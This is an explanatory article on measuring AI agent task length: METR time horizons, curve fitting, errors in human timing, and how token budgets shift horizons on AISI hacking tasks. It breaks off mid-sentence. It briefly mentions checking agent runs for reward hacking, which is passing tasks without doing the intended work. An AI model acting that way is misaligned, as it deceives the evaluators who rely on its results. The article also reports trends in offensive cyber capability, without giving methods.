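# Choosing the unit of task length for forecasts of AI agent capability

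## What task length means for an AI agent and five ways to measure it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step with software tools, instead of answering in a single reply. Forecasters describe agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Five units of length are in common use: the time a skilled person would need, the number of tokens the agent processes, the number of tool actions it takes, the elapsed time, and the money the attempt costs. The same progress looks different in each unit, so the forecast depends on the unit chosen.

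A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, each often a short word or part of a longer one. The model can only produce text on its own, so software called a scaffold gives it the instructions, carries out any tool requests in its output and returns the results. Each tool call, such as running a command or clicking a button, is one tool action. The loop repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) treat the model and its scaffold together as the agent because they test the two together.

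Most AI tests report the percentage of questions a model gets right on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. That percentage is awkward to use in forecasts because it can't exceed 100. Kwa and colleagues observe that benchmarks are saturating faster and faster. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes them. There is then no common scale for comparing its scores with those on the next benchmark. No single benchmark gives informative scores for both GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. Some benchmark makers also keep only the questions that current models fail, so a low score partly reflects this filtering.

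Duration has no upper limit, and its units are familiar to everyone. In the same paper, picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. The same scale covers both GPT-2, at two seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 110 minutes.

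The idea goes back to 2023, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, turned the idea into a measurement called the time horizon in a March 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. An agent's time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that a fitted curve predicts the agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

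In January 2026, for example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used this unit to forecast AI capability at the end of the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. She extended the trend, allowed for some acceleration and arrived at 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year had already happened. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

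### One task, five readings

In an invented task, an online shop's order system charges some customers twice, and an agent finds the fault, repairs it and writes a test that would catch it next time. All the figures for this task are also invented.

| Unit | Reading | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 2 hours for an expert | the task |
| Clock time | 20 minutes | the agent's run |
| Tokens | 3 million | the agent's run |
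| Tool actions | 60 | the agent's run |
| Run cost | $4 | the agent's run |

Human time is a task measure. The repair would be a two-hour job even if no agent had ever attempted it. Tokens, tool actions, clock time and run cost are run measures. They show how much one agent used on one attempt, so they change with the agent even if the task stays the same.

If the company that hosts the model moves it to faster chips, the clock time might drop to 10 minutes while the other measures stay the same. If the company halves its prices, the run costs $2. A new scaffold that lets the model bundle several commands into one call might cut the 60 actions to 20 for the same work. A better model that gets the repair right on the first try would lower all four run measures. In each case, the shop's fault would still take a person two hours to fix.

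According to the FAQ for METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, real agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite, and they look fewer things up. METR does not publish exact clock times for agents because these vary greatly with the setup and the company running the model.

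Run measures can also rise or fall as agents improve, which makes them hard to interpret. A more capable agent may need fewer tokens for the shop repair, yet use more tokens than its predecessor on its longest successful run because it can finish harder jobs. Rising tokens per run could therefore mean that agents are doing bigger jobs or that they are wasting more effort on the same ones. A rise in the time horizon is easier to interpret, provided that the test tasks and the people who set the times stay comparable.

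Human time on a task doesn't depend on the agent, but it varies with who does the task. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's figures are closest to the time a skilled newcomer to a project would take.

The capability curve plots an agent's score against its budget of money, tokens or time, because whether the agent succeeds at all can depend on that budget. In the invented case, the agent might repair the shop's system in one out of ten attempts with 300,000 tokens, five out of ten with 3 million, and six out of ten with 30 million. According to a July 2026 METR note on alternative metrics, a score at some reasonable budget is enough where the curve is nearly flat, but where the curve is still climbing, the score means little unless the budget is reported with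 it.

The time horizon is expressed in human time, but METR also estimates it from runs with a limit on tokens and time, so a different limit could give the same model a different horizon. METR checks after the runs whether the agent had enough tokens.

### A two-hour horizon is not two hours of running time

METR's time horizon is the amount of serial human labour (work done one step after another) that an AI agent can replace with a 50% success rate, according to a January note from METR (2026) on the metric's limits. The most common mistake is to read it as the length of time an agent can work by itself. METR's chart of time horizons is now known well beyond forecasters, and MIT Technology Review has called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

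The difference has practical effects. Suppose the agent in the invented example has a 50% horizon of exactly two hours. It spends 20 minutes on the shop's repair, so it could attempt six jobs of that size in two hours. A manager who mistook the horizon for running time and checked in every two hours would find six finished attempts, about three of them failures.

An agent that runs for eight hours may spend much of that time repeating steps without making progress, so the run alone doesn't show that it has an eight-hour horizon. When Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, they attributed 12 to the agent repeating actions that had already failed. A developer's announcement that an agent worked for a certain number of hours gives only the clock time. To place the agent on a chart of horizons, a reader needs to know what it finished and how long a person would have needed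 to do the same work.

### Why a thousand one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task

When length means human time, METR does not count a collection of short tasks as one long task. Its tasks are coherent units of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts doesn't count as a long task either, because many people, or many copies of a model, could each search a portion. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

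Run measures have no such rule. Repeating the hypothetical repair at a thousand unconnected shops would use 3 billion tokens, take 60,000 tool actions and cost $4,000. It would take 20 minutes if a thousand copies of the agent worked in parallel, or about two weeks if one copy did the shops in turn. The human labour would total 2,000 hours, but no single repair would take more than two. A forecaster who sees only the totals could mistake a large batch of easy work for a very long task.

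The distinction affects how difficult a task is. An agent given ten separate jobs, each with a 50% chance of success, completes five on average. If the ten are chained so that each stage needs a correct result from the one before, and the agent gets no second tries, its chance of finishing is one in 1,024. Real agents do better because they can notice a mistake and go back, and Kwa and colleagues name the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main drivers of the growth in horizons.

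The definition is harder to apply to very long tasks, because people rarely do a months-long task alone, while every task in METR's suite is self-contained. In its January note, METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do that person's job with no feedback. METR had no tasks that involve ongoing exchange with a human, so it could not say which reading was right.

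### What a good unit must do

A unit for forecasting should be measurable, stay stable when technology changes, show a trend that can be extrapolated, and predict something people care about. None of the five units meets all four criteria well.

Run measures are the easiest to obtain, since the scaffold can log every token and action. Measuring human time requires paying skilled people to do the tasks, or guessing the time where that is too expensive, and the resulting horizon estimates are imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The growth rate is much more certain than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than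 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Strong models make the problem worse, because a suite needs tasks long enough for them to fail. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The title of its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

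The order reverses for stability. Faster chips, cheaper computing and new scaffolds change the run measures without changing what agents can accomplish, but they don't affect human time. A task's human time would fall, however, if the people whom evaluators time began to use AI assistants.

A trend extrapolates best when equal steps along the scale are equally hard. Forecasters who draw a straight line through doublings of the time horizon assume that going from 3 minutes to 30 is about as hard as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since each is a tenfold step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step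 from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relation is close to the straight line that METR assumes. An agent whose time horizon rises from 2 to 30 minutes can therefore appear to have improved greatly when most of the apparent gain comes from the scale.

The time horizon is weakest as a predictor of real work. When horizons stood near one hour, the research group Epoch AI pointed out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing them. More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Part of the explanation may be that progress changes which failures remain. The January METR note argues that an agent which needs half as many human interventions will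 probably fail in more complicated ways that each take more human labour to fix, so doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal work, and found the benchmark horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He inferred the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. A gap of that size is still believable, because METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A horizon is therefore of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know what kind of work it refers to.

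## Measuring tasks by how long a human expert takes

METR estimates a time horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, running the agent on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the agent's success to the human times. Several choices in this process can each change the estimate by tens of per cent.

### Choosing the tasks and timing the people

METR's January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are very short tasks from a collection called SWAA, 157 are from a broader collection called HCAST, and five are machine learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. Each task is self-contained and has written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

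Automatic marking makes it affordable to run an agent a thousand times or more, but it excludes work whose quality only a person can judge. METR found in follow-up work that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic. In METR's January note on the metric's limits, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, names two more possible biases. Benchmark makers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. AI developers also train their models extensively on automatically marked tasks, so agents may do better on the suite than they would at ordinary work.

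To get human times, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. METR thinks their times are probably longer than equivalent work would take in an ordinary job, where people already know the background. Suppose an employer wants to apply the figures to work that takes newcomers five times as long as its regular staff, the low end of what METR measured on its own code. A job that the staff finish in two hours is then a ten-hour task on METR's scale, and an agent with an eight-hour horizon will fail at it more often than not.

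A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three contractors need 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 64, or 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 4 hours 40 minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make METR's human times about 25% longer.

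METR leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation because, according to Kwa, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Still, six hours of work without finishing is evidence that a task can take more than six hours. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also objects that METR holds agents to the same 50% success rate at every task length, although people may not reach 50% themselves on very long and difficult tasks.

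### Fitting the curve

METR then runs the agent on each task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers look for reward hacking, which means passing a task without doing the intended work. The evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

The results are a long list of passes and failures. METR summarises them with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones:

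p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h/t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. For each agent, METR finds the values of h and b that make the observed results most probable.

Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of sixteen tasks then carries as much weight as four unrelated tasks. METR calculates the error bars by repeating the fit on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

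An agent might have a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6, which is about the average that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for the original suite. Its 80% horizon is the task length t at which p is 0.8. The odds of success there are 4 to 1, so 0.6 · log2(8/t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Then log2(8/t) is about 2.31 and t is about 1.6 hours. For a 32-hour task, log2(8/32) is −2, so p is 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%.

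| Human time of the task | log2(h/t) | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 2.3 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 65% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 32 hours | −2 | 23% |

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Success declines gradually, so an agent with an 8-hour horizon still fails at one in seven one-hour tasks and completes almost a quarter of the tasks that would take a person four working days. The slope depends on the base of the logarithm, so anyone reusing a published slope needs to know which base was used. METR (2026) uses natural logarithms in a March note on its modelling assumptions, and on that scale the slope for this agent would be 0.87.

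### What the 50% and 80% figures mean

A 50% success rate near the horizon can be an average over tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. METR found that, on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the suite. In 83% of agent-task pairs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected under a model with independent runs. Rerunning a failed task will therefore help less often than the 50% figure suggests.

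The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon, so failures on easy tasks can affect the estimate for hard ones. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. When METR replaced all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a few occur, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which also makes it predict more successes on very long tasks.

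METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. A version in which all models share one slope best predicted results on held-out tasks. None of these curves explains why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and treats the horizons as benchmark-specific summaries, because they depend on the choice of human baseline and the kinds of task.

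Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. For the agent in the worked example, the formula gives a 98% horizon of about 5 minutes, but there is little reason to trust that number because the curve is fitted mainly to much lower success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Nearly all of them would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

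### How the doubling time changed

The first estimate, in March 2025, was that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. Forecasters often quote its doubling time as about four months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months using the old and new suites together.

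A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. But the fall in METR's estimate from seven months to four reflects both different tasks and a shorter span of years.

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
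| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the top right figure uses the old estimates for those models. The long-run doubling time was the same in both versions. On the original tasks, starting in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by 31 days, and switching to the new tasks shortens it by another 34 days.

The new suite made growth look faster by lowering estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The models themselves had not changed. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The 95% confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the original suite and 107 to 161 on the new one.

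The shorter doubling times since 2024 suggest that progress has sped up, but they are based on few AI models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable models of the trend fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data equally well but give very different forecasts. A forecaster who quotes a doubling time should therefore also state the task suite and starting year used.

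### Errors in the human times

Skilled people can take very different amounts of time on the same task. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but many tasks have only one attempt or none.

Random errors in the human times probably inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because an unusually large share of the tasks with the longest recorded times were overestimated. When METR tested the effect by capping every human time at 8 hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%. A second method added artificial noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The estimated reduction was about 30% for leading models, though METR could not rule out anything from zero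 to 60%.

A systematic error in the human times affects the trend much less than it affects any one horizon. If every human time in the suite were twice the true value, every horizon would also double, but the doubling time would stay the same because every horizon changes by the same factor. This is why the doubling times in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed, while the horizons could shift a good deal.

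The doubling time changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Even then, the wide range of lengths limits the effect. The tasks in METR's suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the measured times were correct for the shortest tasks but drifted upwards until they were twice too long for the longest, the true range would be about 12 doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one.

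The same drift would distort recent trends more because they cover less of the range. GPT-4 at 3.6 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes are only about six and a half doublings apart, so the true doubling time over that stretch would be 18% longer than the measured one. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have estimated times.

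The opposite error is also possible. If METR's strongest contractors tended to attempt the hardest tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

### Tasks that are too long to time

Only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have measured human times. For the others, someone estimated how long a person would need. Measuring a 100-hour task with four attempts would take 400 hours of skilled work, and some attempts might fail. This problem becomes more pressing as evaluators add longer tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November.

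With so few long tasks, a handful of them can dominate a result. The horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, which are about 15% of the suite. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

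The error bars are wide because there is little data. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the part of that interval above 30 hours depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

Researchers can avoid timing people by inferring a task's length from how well AI models do on it. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results and then converts it into human time. It covers METR's tasks and those of three other benchmarks. By its estimates, leading models from 2025 complete half of the tasks that take people about 1.4 to 2.5 hours. METR's figures for models from that year range from one hour to more than five.

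The method takes little effort and can be applied to tasks of any length, but it assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, which is what a forecaster would most like to check. If the human times are inferred from the performance of AI models, they can't provide independent evidence for that assumption. Converting difficulty to length also fails when tasks of very different lengths are equally difficult, because a single difficulty then corresponds to many possible lengths.

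### Does difficulty rise steadily with length?

METR's own tasks include such a stretch, the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. To detect it, they replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can be steep in some places and flat in others. They never let the curve fall, and they used one shape for all 26 AI systems. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ.

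To test the new curves, they split the tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions predicted better than the straight-line model on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate curve to each model and had too little data for each.

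The strongest models passed the flat stretch long ago, so the finding has little effect on their horizons. It has more effect on a historical trend that starts in 2023, because GPT-4's horizon was then under 4 minutes and some of the early doublings were easier than the later ones.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their second version also gives each AI system an ability score that isn't converted to minutes or hours. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores nearly matched METR's published horizons, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability in software work even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

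Forecasters face greater uncertainty about tasks longer than 30 hours, where difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate. If it levelled off again, a small gain in ability could move horizons from days to months. If it rose more steeply, horizons could appear to stall while agents continued to improve.

### Other kinds of work

Adam Scholl objects that different kinds of difficulty have no common unit of time. Tracing a software fault and assembling furniture may each take a person an hour, but that doesn't make them equally hard for an AI system. Differences between domains support his objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours for software tasks on the original suite, while Kwa puts its horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

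In some domains, task length hardly predicts failure. METR measures this relationship with the slope b, and its comparison of domains left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, each doubling of length raises the odds of failure by a factor of only 1.28. An agent with that slope and an 8-hour horizon would complete about 80% of 10-minute tasks and 38% of 32-hour tasks, so its horizon would be of little use in deciding which jobs to give it.

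METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos. OpenAI found something similar on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job did not correlate with the models' success, even though price should be a reasonable guide to the hours a job takes. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. This result is harder to reconcile with the time horizon than the video result is, because the jobs are software work. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

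Where task length predicts failure, the growth rates of time horizons vary less across benchmarks than the horizons themselves. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differed widely. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of 4.8 months on a separate machine learning benchmark, close to METR's recent figures. But it puts GPT-4's horizon at 24 minutes and Opus 4.6's at about 38 hours, while METR's estimates are about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

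That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Language models predicted the human times for WeirdML. In Transformer, a publication about AI, a critic of METR's chart makes a similar complaint about METR's comparison of domains. Many of the human times in that comparison are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, and AI developers train their models intensively for all of these benchmarks. The benchmarks could therefore agree because they share the same faults.

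In METR's January note, Kwa concedes much of this, accepting that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude and that the metric doesn't suit every set of tasks. He also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He still defends the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks, which he puts at one doubling every six to seven months.

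## Setting a token budget and counting tokens

A time horizon also depends on the token budget, the number of tokens an agent may use before the evaluator stops it. Tokens work much better as a limit than as a unit of task length, because the number an agent uses depends a good deal on chance.

### The same models under different budgets

The clearest evidence that budgets matter comes from *More compute, more capability* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. It gives horizons for hacking tasks at budgets from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. In each task, the agent has to find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag.

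*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave each model five runs at each of 71 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. When a run grew too long for the model to read in full, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary so the agent could continue. The agent received confirmation when it found a flag, but no signal of partial progress.

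One long run yields results for every smaller budget. If the agent finds the flag after 8 million tokens, the run counts as a success at any budget above that and a failure at any budget below it. Doing this for every run gives a success rate for each budget, and fitting a logistic curve like METR's to those rates gives a horizon.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of one recent leading model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
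| 80% horizon of the current best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Doubling time among models of the past year | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

The doubling times come from *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents…* in The Decoder. AISI itself reports that the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

A larger token budget steepens the trend because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. Suppose raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the task length last year's best model can handle from 10 minutes to 20, and this year's from 2 hours to 14. The year's progress is then a factor of 12 (3.6 doublings) at the small budget and a factor of 42 (5.4 doublings) at the large one.

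The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an earlier post on the same kind of tasks, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the data. The fit also penalizes extreme values, which affects the estimate most when a model passes nearly every task. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. At one doubling every 50 days, horizons would grow about 160-fold in a year, so a forecaster should be cautious about extending that rate far.

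Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, found a similar effect on a set of 291 hacking tasks. Ten security professionals helped to calibrate the human times. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus's estimates that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. Those estimates used a budget of two million tokens. Raising the budget to ten million increased the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, one of the best models, from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

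An evaluator can save money by rerunning only the tasks that the agent failed at the smaller budget. But the agent then gets a second try at each, so the horizon would probably rise a little even without more tokens. Scoring one set of long runs at several budgets avoids this problem.

The effect was roughly the same size in both studies. In the Lyptus comparison, five times the budget gave 3.4 times the horizon. In the AISI comparison, 20 times the budget gave seven times the horizon for the best models. Each doubling of the budget therefore lengthened the horizon by about 69% in the first case and 57% in the second. These figures allow a crude comparison of hacking horizons measured at different budgets, but only for recent models and within the range tested.

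### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so they are the first to exceed a fixed budget. The invented shop repair from earlier takes a person two hours and the agent 3 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human time. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens is enough for a one-hour job but not for the two-hour repair or an eight-hour job, which would need 12 million. The evaluator records the two longer jobs as failures and fits the curve as if the agent can't do tasks of that length.

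*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With less than 30 million tokens, no model succeeded at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

Success rises gradually with the token budget because runs differ in how many tokens they need. In the study with Irregular, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Someone who saw only the 5% figure could easily conclude that the model was harmless.

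### Why AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, knowing that this understated what the models could do. A constant limit makes models from different years comparable. If AISI had raised the budget with each new release, some of the apparent progress would have come from the larger budgets.

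The cap also kept the tasks difficult enough for AISI to calculate a horizon. Without it, AISI explains, the newest models succeeded too often. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

But a tight cap changes what the horizon measures. Suppose a new model can solve the same tasks as its predecessor with half the tokens. Its horizon at 50 million tokens would hardly change, while its horizon at 2.5 million would rise because more of the long tasks would fit within the cap. The 4.7-month figure therefore combines growth in what models can do with gains in token efficiency. It is useful for forecasting what people with small budgets can achieve, but less useful for forecasting what a well-funded attacker can.

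The 4.7-month doubling time describes models since late 2024, while the 60% difference in steepness applies to models of the past year, whose horizons were already doubling every two to three months at the small budget. Dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 therefore does not give the doubling time at 50 million tokens. If any single model is left out, the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the budget and the starting date both matter more than any one model does.

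Readers also need to check the token budget on each chart, since it can vary within a report. AISI's report on Mythos Preview uses 2.5 million tokens per run in its chart of easier tasks and 50 million in its chart of harder ones. In a later comparison, AISI went back to 2.5 million and found GLM-5.2, an open model, level with the best models released four months before it. If closed models make better use of large budgets, that four-month gap would be wider at 50 million.

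### Where extra tokens stop helping

Large token budgets may help more in hacking than in most fields, since an agent can try an attack and see at once whether it worked. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at AISI, ran six models from 2025 and 2026 on five benchmarks in other fields. They let the agents submit answers repeatedly and gave them larger budgets than usual. The last column of the table gives each gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming the gain is spread evenly over the range.

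| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |
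| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores were still rising for all six models at the 10-million-token limit. The average gain was small, but the budget rose by little more than a third. HealthBench scores barely changed with 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models.

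AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where the agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows that the benefit of extra tokens can differ even within security. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with the token budget. On a defensive benchmark called BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with relatively few tokens, and runs that used more did not reliably do better.

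Gains also tend to shrink at very large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept producing better solutions up to the largest budget, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then declined. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that the gain between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens would repeat between 50 million and a billion.

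### Tokens as a measure of task length

If longer tasks need more tokens, the number of tokens might serve as a unit of task length. To see how closely token counts agree with human time, AISI compared the two on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, it used the fewest tokens that any observed agent had needed to solve it. The agents used 20 models for METR's tasks and 11 for AISI's.

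The relation is a power law:

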